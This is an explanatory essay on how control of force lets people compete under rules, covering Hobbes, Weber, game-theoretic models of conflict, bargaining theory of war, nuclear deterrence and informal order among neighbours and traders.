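# How violence is controlled so that people can compete under rules

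## Why competition under rules depends on control of force

Markets, elections and courts all depend on some way of stopping people from taking by force what they would otherwise have to gain by producing, trading, persuading or winning a vote. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a cheaper rival and a minister who loses an election both accept a loss they might have avoided by fighting. Markets and elections last only as long as most losers accept their losses.

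If neither can damage the other's property, two furniture firms in the same town compete by cutting prices, delivering faster or making better chairs. The worse firm loses sales and may close, but customers get cheaper chairs and the owner of the failed firm still has a building to sell. If either firm could burn down the other's warehouse without being punished, the advantage would pass from the firm with the better chairs to the firm more willing to start a fire. Both would hire guards and keep less stock to limit their losses in a fire. If a firm could spend 100 on chairs that would sell for 120, but had a one-in-four chance of losing them all, its expected takings would be 90 and a sensible owner would not buy the chairs. The threat of fire could therefore leave the town short of furniture even if no warehouse burned.

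Violence here means physical force, or the threat of it, against people or their property. Rules are shared limits on what people may do to one another, and they might allow price cuts but forbid arson. An enforcer is a person or body that punishes rule-breaking by force and is strong enough for others to believe the threat. Under anarchy, no one above the parties has the power to enforce rules on them. The economist Jack Hirshleifer, in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), treated anarchy as a fragile kind of order in which people seize and defend resources with no regulation from above, although in everyday speech the word suggests chaos.

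Competition within rules can still be ruthless. Hirshleifer grouped lawsuits, strikes and takeover battles with wars because in all of them people struggle over who gets what already exists. They differ from wars in what the loser can lose. A firm that loses a lawsuit pays the damages the judge sets, rather than losing whatever the winner can take or destroy, as it would in a fight.

Competition by force survives inside well-policed countries, in trades that operate outside the law. Australia taxes cigarettes heavily, and its statistics bureau estimates that about 80 per cent of the tobacco consumed there in 2025 was illegal, up from 12 per cent in 2017, according to The Queenslander's *Couple’s tax fix plea as tobacco fire guts cafe dream* (2026). A smuggler cannot sue a rival or ask the police to guard a shipment. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission's *Submission Inquiry into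 the Illegal tobacco crisis in Australia* (2026) attributes more than 200 fire bombings and at least three homicides since 2023 to the fight for this market, and describes criminal groups driving out lawful shops by extortion and intimidation. Insurance costs have risen for tobacconists and for the shops near them. In October 2026 an arson attack on a Melbourne tobacconist also wrecked the vegan café next door, costing its owners well over 100,000 Australian dollars; police had no sign that the tobacconist sold illegal cigarettes. The tax makes smuggling very profitable, and critics of the government blame it for the violence. But many other profitable trades operate without fire bombings, because their competitors can turn to the police and the courts.

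### Hobbes's argument

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of why people without an enforcer end up fighting. He argued that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but never by enough to be safe, because the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by teaming up with others who feel the same threat. People of about equal ability have similar hopes of getting what they want, so when two people want something that only one of them can have, they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a good house should therefore expect others to band together and take it. The new owners then face the same danger from others.

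Distrust, which Hobbes called diffidence, makes matters worse. Since nobody can be sure who is planning an attack, the safest course is to strike first and keep subduing others until no one left is dangerous. Hobbes argued that this happens even if only some people enjoy conquest for its own sake. Their neighbours, who would happily live quiet lives, may still have to attack because they cannot hold out for long by defence alone while the conquerors gain power. People therefore fight for safety as well as for gain and reputation.

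Hobbes defined war as the whole period in which people know that others are ready to fight and have no assurance to the contrary. He compared it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. War in this sense does economic damage even before any fighting starts. There is "no place for industry, because the fruit thereof is uncertain", and so no farming, shipping, building or learning. The owner who decides not to buy chairs because of a one-in-four risk of fire is reasoning the same way.

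Hobbes admitted that this condition had never prevailed over the whole world. As evidence for it, he noted that his readers armed themselves for journeys and locked their doors and even their chests, although their country had laws and armed officers. He also cited civil wars as showing how people live once they lose a government they used to fear. Locked doors are weak evidence, since they show only that some people steal. His best example may be kings, who have no power above them and confront one another with forts, guns and spies. Yet Hobbes noted that their rivalry does not cause the misery he described, because each king protects the industry of his own subjects. Anarchy among a few well-armed rulers therefore seems easier to live with than anarchy among individuals.

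The argument depends on people being roughly equal in their ability to harm one another. Someone too strong to be harmed by stealth or by an alliance would have no reason to fear a first strike, and others could not expect to win by striking first.

### The argument as a game

Modern philosophers have restated Hobbes's argument using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, trace the best-known version to John Rawls and David Gauthier, who read Hobbes's natural condition as a prisoner's dilemma. In the furniture example, each firm either keeps the peace or attacks without knowing what the other will do, and the numbers represent how well each firm does.

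| | Firm B keeps the peace | Firm B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps the peace** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **Firm A attacks** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

These are the usual textbook values and the defaults in Axelrod's *Play Contexts and Generic Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the manual of a software library for simulating such games. Any numbers with the same ranking would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* ranks the payoffs, from highest to lowest, as temptation (here 5), reward (3), punishment (1) and "sucker" (0).

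If firm B keeps the peace, firm A gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If B attacks, A gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for A whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. If they play only once, both attack and each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. If they expect to meet repeatedly, the prospect of retaliation can change this result.

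A promise does not help, because it leaves all four payoffs unchanged. Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan*'s chapter on the origin of the commonwealth that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". An enforcer changes the payoffs by penalizing any attacker. Attacking a peaceful rival now yields 5 minus the penalty, against 3 for keeping the peace, so any penalty above 2 deters it. The same penalty also makes it unprofitable to attack a rival who attacks. If the enforcer catches only half of all attackers, the penalty has to exceed 4.

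Schaefer and Sohn think the prisoner's dilemma misrepresents Hobbes. Every player in it prefers attacking a peaceful neighbour to living in peace with them, while Hobbes wrote of people who would be content with peace. Fear plays no part in the players' choices, since attacking is each player's better choice whatever the other does. The players are also all alike, although the people Hobbes described differ from one another.

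The philosopher Michael Moehler has proposed an assurance game instead, in which both sides like mutual peace best. Changing the 5 in the table to 2 produces such a game. A firm that is sure its rival will keep the peace now does the same, because it gets 3 from peace and only 2 from attacking. But if it thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that its rival will be peaceful, keeping the peace yields 1.2 on average and attacking yields 1.4, so it attacks even though it prefers mutual peace. With these numbers, attacking has the higher average payoff whenever the firm puts the chance of a peaceful rival below one half.

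Schaefer and Sohn object that this game does not show that war is inevitable, since peace is also a stable outcome. They add that real people could talk first or move in turn. In their own model, people care how their holdings compare with those of others but cannot tell how much others care. Trust then breaks down until everyone's best move is to attack, even if no one enjoys conquest. This is closer to Hobbes's argument, but it depends on his assumption that people measure themselves against their neighbours.

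An enforcer's main task depends on the model. In the prisoner's dilemma, it has to deter people who would rather attack. In the assurance game, it mostly has to convince peaceful people that others will be deterred. A modest penalty that everyone knows about may do this better than a harsh one that few believe will be imposed.

Montreal provided a rough test on 7 October 1969, when its 3,800 police officers walked out over pay. According to Time's *City Without Cops* (1969), the first bank robbery came by 11.20 that morning, and shops began to close by noon. That evening a group of taxi drivers attacked a competitor, the Murray Hill Limousine Service. They were angry that it held the lucrative right to serve the airport while taxis were shut out, and they led a crowd to its garage and set fire to its buses. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)* puts the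 crowd at up to 800. The company's armed guards and some 25 provincial police could not hold the crowd off, and a police corporal was shot dead. Looting spread downtown. The army and an emergency back-to-work law ended the disorder after about 16 hours and two to three million dollars' worth of damage.

Most Montrealers, however, attacked nobody. Time blamed a fairly small group for most of the damage and reported that less committed people joined in only once the looting had begun, while ordinary citizens did little worse than run red lights. This fits a mixture of a few aggressors, some opportunists and a peaceful majority better than a population of identical prisoner's-dilemma players, who would have behaved far worse. The strike is a limited test, though, because it lasted only a day, everybody could expect the police back soon, and the city had already been living with bombings and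 gang violence for years.

### Weber's definition of the state

Hobbes wanted a common power strong enough to keep everyone in awe. Most later writers start from the definition of such a power that the German sociologist Max Weber gave in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). Weber thought the state could not be defined by its aims, so he defined it by the means peculiar to it, physical force. He called the state a community that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a given territory. Force need not be the state's usual tool, and courts and tax offices do most of their work without using it.

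The word "successfully" separates a state from a group that only claims to be one. The state's monopoly is over the right to use force, so others may use it only as far as the state permits, as when a householder fights off a burglar. Robbers and fire bombers violate the monopoly but don't end it, provided that the state can usually punish them and nobody regards them as a rival government. Success is therefore a matter of degree, and it fell sharply for a night during Montreal's police strike.

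Weber used "legitimate" to mean "considered to be legitimate", so the word describes what the ruled believe and doesn't imply moral approval. They may obey because their ancestors did, because they are devoted to a particular leader, or because they accept the legal rules under which an official acts. He added that rulers also keep their staff through pay and honour. A state whose subjects think it is entitled to command needs less force than one that must frighten each of them into obeying.

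A state claims to be the only body that licenses force, but only within its own territory. Other states make the same claim in theirs, and no common enforcer stands over them all, so they are in the position of Hobbes's kings. Weber was describing the states of his own day, and he noted that in the past many other institutions, beginning with the kin group, used force as a matter of course. He also used the word "anarchy" more narrowly than it is used here, to mean a society in which no institution uses violence at all. Two armed clans with no judge over them live in anarchy in the sense used here, but not in his.

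### Why large groups do not simply agree on peace

If everyone gains from an enforcer, people might agree to set one up, as Hobbes imagined. In his account, each person covenants with every other to give up the right of self-government to one man or one assembly, on condition that the rest do the same. But Hobbes also wrote that covenants without the sword are only words, and when people make this covenant, no enforcer yet exists to hold them to it.

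In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the American economist Mancur Olson (1993) argued that people in a large society have little selfish reason to work for peace. Peace benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to bring it about, so a person who works for it bears the whole burden but receives only a share of the gain, about one-millionth in a society of a million. Suppose a night of guard duty costs the guard 50 dollars in lost sleep and work and saves the community 5,000 dollars in thefts, spread evenly. In a band of 50 people, the guard's own share is 100 dollars, so the duty is worth doing even for a selfish person. In a city of a million, the share is half a cent, so no selfish person will do it, even though the duty still saves the community a hundred times what it costs the guard.

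Small groups have a further advantage. When there are only a few families, each can see what the others do and make its cooperation depend on theirs. Olson pointed out that the simplest hunting and gathering societies live in bands of about 50 to 100 people, including children, and that anthropologists find they normally keep order by consent, often without a chief. A band that quarrels too much splits in two. This is evidence against Hobbes's view that many peoples of America lived in his state of war. But small size may not fully explain this order. Such bands also own little worth stealing, and Olson observed that they have no reason to take slaves, because a captive could not produce enough to make guarding worthwhile.

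Olson wrote that nobody has ever found a large population that obtained peace through an agreement among its members. Staying in small groups does not solve the problem. Hobbes observed that a small group is vulnerable because a few extra fighters on the other side are enough to decide the outcome, and that the number of people needed for safety depends on the enemy they fear. Groups small enough to agree on peace are therefore often too small to defend themselves.

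Hobbes also allowed that a common power could arise by conquest, and Olson thought it usually did. In Olson's account, governments of large populations have mostly come from whoever could organise the most violence, once they found that regular taxes brought in more than plunder.

### Two problems

An enforcer with that origin has made no promise to anyone. Even in Hobbes's peaceful version, the subjects make their covenant with one another, and the sovereign is not a party to it. So there are two problems to solve. The first is how to bring force under control when each person would rather leave the work to others and has reason to strike first. The second is how to make the controller follow rules. James Madison put them in this order when he argued for the United States Constitution in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788, reprinted by the National Constitution Center), writing that a government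 must first be able to control the governed and that something must then "oblige it to control itself".

In the furniture game, an enforcer must be able to take more than 2 from either firm to make peace the better choice. That enforcer can also take as much from a firm that has never burned anything.

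## Fighting, bargaining and deterrence when nobody enforces the rules

Parties who fear such an enforcer may prefer to do without one, and some, such as states and smugglers, have no choice. Yet most neighbouring states are at peace in most years, and rival gangs often leave one another alone for long periods. Economists explain part of this by treating arms as an investment that uses resources the parties could put to other uses. Political scientists add models of bargaining, in which armed parties compare a war with a deal, and of deterrence, in which fear of retaliation keeps them from attacking.

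### Guns or goods

A model of armed competition needs a rule that turns spending on arms into a chance of winning. Economists call this rule a contest success function. In the most common version, A and B stand for what the two sides spend, and A's chance of winning is

Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Bᵐ)

The exponent m measures how decisive fighting is, which depends largely on military technology. When m is higher, a small advantage in effort raises the chance of victory more, and less depends on luck. If A spends twice as much as B, A wins 59 per cent of the time when m is one half, 67 per cent when m is 1 and 80 per cent when m is 2. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, knew of no one who had estimated such a function from data, so the numbers below illustrate the reasoning and do not describe real armies.

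Suppose two clans each have 100 days of labour a month. A day's work produces either one unit of food or one unit of arms. The clans then fight, and the winner takes all the food. If neither had arms, each could expect 100 units of food. But one clan could take 199 by spending one day on arms, so both arm themselves.

With m at 1, they stop when each spends 50 days. Each clan then has an even chance of winning a harvest of 100, worth 50 on average, and the harvest is half what it would have been without fighting. Either clan would do worse by changing alone. If it cut back to 40 days, it would have a four-in-nine chance of winning a harvest of 110, worth 48.9 on average. If it went up to 60, it would have a six-in-eleven chance of winning a harvest of 90, worth 49.1.

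Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive this result for two parties, and the same reasoning covers any number. Let n equal parties each have resources R and spend G on arms. One more unit of arms raises a party's chance of winning by m(n−1)/(n²G), and the prize is the total output, n(R−G). The same unit also shrinks total output by 1, of which the party would have expected to win 1/n. The gain and the loss are equal when each party spends

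G = R · m(n−1) / (1 + m(n−1))

| Decisiveness | Share spent on arms, two parties | Share spent on arms, five parties |
|---|---|---|
| m = ½ | 33% | 67% |
| m = 1 | 50% | 80% |
| m = 2 | 67% | 89% |

With n parties, a party that takes labour away from farming bears only 1/n of the loss, so waste increases with the number of parties. In a group of five, the other four would probably have received four fifths of the food that party did not grow.

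Resources matter surprisingly little in this model. If one clan has 120 days and the other 80, both still spend 50 on arms. The richer clan grows 70 units of food and the poorer one 30, and each can expect to end up with 50. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. Productivity matters more, and being more productive lowers a clan's chance of winning. Suppose both clans have 100 days, but one grows four units of food a day and the other grows one. The more productive clan spends about 42 days on arms while the other spends 83, because each day away from the fields loses it four times as much food. It grows 233 of the 250 units but has only a one-in-three chance of keeping any.

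Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, connects this result to the repeated conquest of rich, settled lands by poorer peoples from Central Asia, which the medieval historian Ibn Khaldun made the basis of a theory of history. Skaperdas warns against taking the result literally, because the party with more resources tends to have more power if the parties produce different kinds of goods or dislike risk.

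With this formula the clans can never both disarm, since one unit of arms always beats none, but with other technologies of fighting they can. Suppose the first day spent on arms raises a clan's chance of winning only from 50 to 50.1 per cent. With a harvest of 200 units, that day adds 0.2 units to the food the clan can expect to win, but the lost work takes away half a unit, so neither clan arms. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, found that conflict is not inevitable even when parties meet only once. He also found that one party can dominate the other even when they cooperate, so peace without property rights need not be fair.

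### When anarchy lasts

The clans' contest happens once. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer asked what happens when parties use the resources they win in one round to arm for the next. Suppose two sides divide resources in proportion to their chances of winning, each always puts the same fraction of its resources into fighting, and one side starts with twice as much as the other. If m is one half, the larger side's lead shrinks to 1.4 to 1 after one round and 1.2 to 1 after two. If m is 2, its lead grows to 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 256 to 1.

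Anarchy can therefore last only if m is low enough that fighting effort has strongly diminishing returns. Hirshleifer's other condition is that each party's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. In the guns-or-goods example with m at 1, each clan can expect 16.7 units of food if there are six clans and 14.3 if there are seven. If a clan needs 15 units to survive, a seventh clan's arrival leaves all of them with too little.

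Hirshleifer expected failed anarchy to become either a more organised system, such as a hierarchy in which one party rules the rest, or "amorphy", a formless scramble in which nobody holds resources for long enough to defend them. Fish in the open sea live in amorphy because their food moves around too much to make a territory worth guarding. A high m makes hierarchy more likely, since whoever gets ahead pulls further ahead. Hirshleifer thought the conditions for anarchy were fragile but not impossibly strict, since he counted states, the gangs of Prohibition-era Chicago and the elephant seals of *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* as living in it.

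Economists disagree about how fragile anarchy is, and *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham 2009) surveys several replies to Hirshleifer's model. Grossman, Kim and Mendoza distinguished the land people fight over from the time and effort they fight with. A party that loses its land can still fight to get it back, so one defeat does not automatically lead to the next, and anarchy can survive even without strongly diminishing returns to fighting. Hausken argued that each member of a group would like the others to do the fighting, so groups fight less than a single actor would. Dowd objected that Hirshleifer's model omits the customs and private judges that people develop.

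The number of rivals may matter as much as how decisive fighting is. Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, models power as a stock that families or factions build up because it raises their chances in later conflicts. Closely matched rivals push each other to build more, while those who fall far behind lose the incentive to catch up. A small number of rivals can stay roughly equal, but when there are enough of them, a few end up with most of the power. Papazyan had politics inside countries in mind, including lobbying and campaign money as well as weapons. If the result carries over to armed groups, a balance among a hundred of them is less likely to last than one among three or four.

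### Why armed parties usually settle

Armed groups don't have to fight. War kills people and burns crops, so both sides would do better to agree on the likely outcome instead. The political scientist James Fearon started his theory of war from this point in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), where he argued against scholars who held that rational leaders sometimes fight because no peaceful bargain suits both.

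Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both therefore prefer to war any split that gives A more than 0.5 and B more than 0.3, which means any split where A gets between 0.5 and 0.7. The width of this range, 0.2, is the sum of the two sides' costs. Such a range exists however strong either side is, as long as war costs something and the parties can divide the territory.

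Skaperdas gives two more reasons to settle rather than fight. Most people would rather have a sure 60 per cent of something than a 60 per cent chance of all of it. A war may also leave the winner with too much land for its people to farm and the loser with too many refugees for its remaining land.

But the parties still arm when they settle, because each side's share depends on how it would do in a war. Suppose the parties dispute 100 units, m is 1, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. If they expect to fight, each spends 20 on arms and ends up with 20 on average. If they expect to divide the prize according to their chances of winning, each spends 25 and ends up with 25. They arm more heavily when they expect peace because there is more to divide. If they instead follow a rule that gives less weight to arms and more to an equal split, each might spend 20 and end up with 30. The customs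 and institutions through which states negotiate can therefore prevent a good deal of waste, even though nobody can force a state to respect them.

### Why deals fail

If a better deal always exists, wars need explaining. Fearon put most of the weight on two causes, private information and the commitment problem.

Private information can lead to war because neither side knows exactly how strong or determined the other is. Suppose B believes there is a one-in-four chance that A's probability of winning is 0.8, and that otherwise it is 0.6. Suppose also that fighting would inflict losses on each side equal to 0.1 of what is in dispute. The stronger A would then accept no less than a 0.7 share, and the weaker A no less than 0.5. If B offers 0.7, both kinds of A accept and B keeps 0.3. If B offers 0.5, the weaker A accepts and B keeps 0.5, but the stronger A fights, which leaves B with an expected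 0.1. The low offer gives B 0.4 on average, so B makes it and runs a 25 per cent risk of war.

A could tell B that it is strong, but a weak A would say the same to get a better offer. Showing B evidence may not help either, if A's strength depends on a secret weapon or plan that would lose its value once B knew about it. Sometimes the only convincing way to show strength is to mobilise an army or begin to fight, which is costly and may itself start the war.

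This account explains why wars are possible better than it explains which disputes become wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example, the same offer from B leads to peace three times out of four.

A commitment problem arises when a deal that would suit everyone fails because one party will later be able and tempted to break it. It can cause a war even if both sides know everything. Suppose again that A would win today with probability 0.6, but B is growing quickly and will soon cut A's chance to 0.3. Nearly all the territory's value lies in the future, so a generous payment this year cannot make up for a bad deal later. Once B is strong, it can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war and will not leave A more than 0.4. A expects 0.5 from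 fighting now, so it attacks.

B would gladly promise A half the territory for ever to avoid this, but the promise is worthless because B will have reason to demand more once it is stronger. In general, A does better to attack when its chance of winning will fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the fall is 0.3 and the costs are 0.2. If A's chance fell only to 0.5, a later deal could still give A as much as 0.6, and the two sides might avoid war. In 1914 some German generals wanted war soon because they expected Russia's rearmament to put Germany at a disadvantage within about three years.

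The cost of staying armed can also push both sides to war. In an example from Skaperdas, two states share 100 units a year and each must spend 20 on arms, so peace leaves each with 30. A war this year would destroy 20 units and leave each with 20 on average. But it would also eliminate the loser, and the winner would have the full 100 in the next period without needing arms. Each state can therefore expect an average of 50 in the next period if they fight now, against 30 under continued peace. A state prefers to fight if it values the next period more than half as much as this one.

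Here patience leads to war, because the victim of a successful attack will not be there to retaliate. In the furniture game, firms that expected to meet again had reason to keep the peace, because an attacker would face retaliation later. *A Dynamic Model of Conflict and Appropriation* (Eggert, Itaya and Mino, 2010) also finds that patience reduces conflict, but it assumes that nobody can remove a rival. Its contestants work to build up a shared stock, such as cleared land, and also try to grab it from one another. The more patient they are, the less they grab. Whether concern for the future favours peace therefore depends on whether a single victory can remove a rival for good.

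Some stakes are hard to divide, such as a throne or a holy site. Slantchev (2005), in *Causes of War*, lists indivisibility as a separate cause of war, alongside the costs of peace. Fearon gave it less weight, because rulers can usually pay one another off or take turns. They could also draw lots. If A has a 0.6 chance in the draw and B has 0.4, each does better by 0.1 than it would in a war. But the loser of the draw gets nothing, while it could still expect to gain something from a war, so it may refuse to accept the result, which brings back the commitment problem. Elections have the same weakness. *Vote or fight* (2021) treats voting as a substitute for fighting over indivisible power, provided that the losing side accepts the outcome.

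### Deterrence and the security dilemma

If deals are unreliable, each party will want enough arms to deter an attack. But the same arms may make it more dangerous to its neighbours. A state that doubles its army because it fears invasion could also use that army to invade. Its neighbour cannot see its motives and arms too, and both may end up less safe. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. It resembles the assurance game, in which people who prefer peace attack because they doubt that others will keep it.

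The severity of the dilemma depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to take something by force compared with holding it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add a defender's advantage to the contest formula by weighting the two sides' efforts unequally. If a defender with equal arms wins three times out of four, and m is 1, an attacker needs three times the defender's arms for an even chance, so two equally armed states can both be safe. If the attacker has the advantage, two equally armed states cannot both be safe, and each has reason to strike first even if it wants nothing from the other. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it also matters whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A state that builds fortresses alarms its neighbours less than one that builds bombers.

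Where there are more than two states, weaker ones can also join forces against a strong one, which is known as the balance of power. Suppose that three states have strengths of 45, 30 and 25, and that m is 2. The strongest would beat the second in a war about 69 per cent of the time, but would beat the other two together only about 40 per cent of the time. The weakest state has good reason to help the second, because if the strongest absorbed the second, the weakest would face a rival with a strength of 75 and have a 10 per cent chance of surviving a war.

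England played this part in Europe for centuries. According to Levine and Modica, it constantly intervened in continental conflicts, always on the weaker side, and could do this because the sea protected it. Their theory predicts that one power will come to dominate an area unless outsiders with this kind of protection keep interfering. The balance of power is better at preventing one state from ruling the rest than at preventing war, since England often kept the balance by fighting. It is also open to Olson's objection that each member of an alliance would like the others to do the hard part. Napoleon's enemies needed several coalitions and more than a decade to defeat him.

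### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons changed the expected payoff from war more than any earlier weapon did. In Fearon's example, suppose the cost of war rises from 0.1 to 10 for each side, ten times the value of the territory. A now expects 0.6 − 10 = −9.4 from fighting, so it prefers any share to war, even none. A also no longer has reason to attack to prevent a coming shift in power, because its chance of winning can fall by at most 1 and the combined cost of war is 20. Even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. An attacker who would gain 1 but lose 10 if the other side retaliated should hold back if it puts the chance of retaliation above about one in ten.

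Nuclear deterrence works only if the victim can still retaliate after an attack. If country A could destroy all of country B's nuclear weapons by surprise, A would suffer very little in a war. Knowing this, B might launch at the first sign of trouble rather than lose its weapons, and A would have to worry about that. Strategists therefore put great importance on secure second-strike forces, which can survive a surprise attack and hit back. Submarines hidden at sea are the standard example.

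Such forces make relative numbers less important. In the contest formula, A's chance depends on the ratio of its arms to B's. But if B has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent of them, the remaining 50 can still destroy 50 cities, whether A began with 1,000 warheads or 5,000. Beyond that point, neither side gains much by building more weapons. A shield against missiles can be threatening, because a country that could stop 50 warheads might risk a first strike that left its enemy with 50 or fewer. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, in a treaty that the United States left in 2002.

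Deterrence has a commitment problem of its own. Retaliating after a nuclear attack would not bring a country's cities back, so an attacker might doubt that the country would do it. The doubt is greater when the threat protects another country. Charles de Gaulle built a French nuclear force partly because he did not believe an American president would sacrifice New York for Paris. Nuclear threats also work poorly in small disputes, because hardly anyone would believe a threat to destroy a country over a few border posts. Two nuclear powers may therefore feel safe enough to fight a limited war, as India and Pakistan did in Kargil in 1999.

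### The record since 1945

Much of the record since 1945 fits the theory. The United States and the Soviet Union were hostile for more than forty years and armed each other's enemies, but they never fought a war directly. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki. When nuclear powers have fought one another, as Soviet and Chinese troops did on their border in 1969, they have kept the fighting small. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO countries sent weapons but did not send their armies to fight.

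Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973 although they had reason to think that Israel had nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, a nuclear power, in 1982. In both cases the attackers wanted limited territory and apparently did not expect a nuclear reply.

The long absence of war between great powers since 1945 gives some reason to think that they fight less often than they used to, but little reason to think that the risk of a very large war has gone. Between 1815 and 1945 great powers fought one another in about seven wars, from the Crimean War to the Second World War, or one every 19 years. If wars still came at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 81 years since would be little more than 1 per cent. That suggests something changed, though the calculation treats the wars as independent, and three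 of the seven came within eleven years, while Italy and Germany were uniting. Some historians would also count the Korean War, in which Chinese and American troops fought each other, and that would shorten the quiet period. If only the two world wars count, the chance of 81 years without another is about 29 per cent. Europe's great powers had also gone 43 years without fighting one another when war broke out in 1914.

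Even if the decline is real, nuclear weapons may not have caused it. Over the same decades, American alliances kept old enemies on the same side, trade grew, more European countries became democracies, and memories of two world wars were still vivid. No one can rerun those decades without nuclear weapons to separate their effect from the others.

Luck may also have helped prevent nuclear war. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were approaching, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. Had he or his superiors decided otherwise, a nuclear war might have followed, leaving few survivors. Even if the risk of nuclear war had been a steady 1 per cent a year since 1945, the world would have had a 44 per cent chance of avoiding one until now.

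## Keeping order without a ruler

Nuclear powers keep the peace, so far as they do, because each can ruin the other. Herders, traders and farmers without a ruler have had to settle smaller matters, such as debts and stolen cattle, with much weaker threats. Some have relied on self-enforcing arrangements, in which each party finds it worthwhile to keep the rules without an outside enforcer. Others have relied on private force, from relatives who take revenge or paid protectors.

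### What repeated dealings can do

The two firms in the furniture game attack each other if they meet only once. Suppose they expect to meet every year, and each keeps the peace until the other attacks, then attacks every year after that. A firm that attacks first gains 2 that year, because it gets 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later year, because it gets 1 instead of 3.

The result depends on how much the firm cares about later years. Let w be the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one. The round after next then counts for w², and all the later rounds together count for w + w² + w³ and so on, which adds up to w/(1−w). Peace pays if 2w/(1−w) is at least 2, which means that w must be at least 0.5. For any payoffs, with T for temptation, R for reward and P for punishment, the condition is

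w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The weight combines patience with the chance of meeting again. If a firm values a payment next year at 90 per cent of the same payment now, the chance of another round must be at least 56 per cent.

A threat to attack for ever is harsher than necessary, and one misunderstanding would end the peace permanently. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, analysed a milder rule, under which an offender makes amends by behaving honestly for one round while the next partner cheats him. With the furniture payoffs, the offender gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so w must be at least two thirds. The punisher has a reason to punish because doing so earns 5. Both rules fail if the firms know which round will be their last. Neither can be punished after that round, so both attack in it. They then have no peace to protect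 in the round before, so they attack in that one too, and so on back to the first.

In larger groups, honesty depends on information as well as patience. Suppose 100 traders pair off at random in every round. If only the victim remembers an offence, the offender meets the victim again in only one round out of 99 on average, and honesty is the better choice only if w is at least 0.99. If everyone hears of the offence and responds as the victim would, the threshold falls back to 0.5. With these payoffs, the threshold equals 1/(1+s), where s is the share of later partners who know and respond. It is about 0.67 if half of them do and 0.91 if a tenth do.

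### Neighbours, agents and strangers

When cattle stray in Shasta County, California, everyone knows whose they are. In most of the county, owners are not liable if their cattle accidentally wander onto unfenced land. Since 1945, however, the county board has been able to "close the range" in a district, which makes owners pay for any damage. The law professor Robert Ellickson went there to study the effect of closing the range, and reported in *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986) that it did not change the quality of the fences.

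The economist Ronald Coase had predicted such a result for a different reason. He argued that if bargaining cost nothing, neighbours would trade their rights until they reached the same arrangement under either law. Ellickson found that they ignored the law, because learning and enforcing legal rules takes time and money. They followed a local norm that owners answer for their animals, roughly remembered who owed whom a favour, and put up with small losses. If a neighbour persistently ignored the norm, they turned to gossip, then to threats, and occasionally to harming the animals. People who will share fences and water for decades have a w close to 1, and the stake is often a few bales of hay. The police were also there to deal with serious violence, so Shasta County is better evidence about small disputes than about life without a state.

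The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from North Africa who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the 11th century. Many of their letters survived in a synagogue in Old Cairo. A merchant who sent pepper to Sicily needed an agent to sell it there and could not see what price the agent got. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the merchants formed a "coalition" whose members hired one another as agents, passed on news of dishonesty and expected everyone to shun a cheat. Shunning a cheat was in each merchant's own interest, because an agent whom nobody else will hire has little to lose by cheating again. A merchant does better to hire someone with a reputation to protect.

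The letters include the case of a trader called Abūn ben Sadaqa. After people accused him of embezzling a Maghribi's money, a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters, and Abūn complained that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been". But the historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie deny that a coalition existed. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, they argue that the traders used the formal legal system to enforce agreements with their agents, and that a smaller network of trusted associates added some informal pressure.

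Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied that he had never denied Maghribis used courts, and that the works his critics cite describe only four legal disputes over agents. In one quarrel, a merchant in Egypt appealed to a court several times without result, then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" about his agent's conduct. By Greif's count, fewer than 2 per cent of known Maghribi agents and partners were Muslims, though Jews and Muslims often did other business together. In Genoa, by contrast, at least 18 per cent of the value that merchants sent abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164 involved someone from outside the city.

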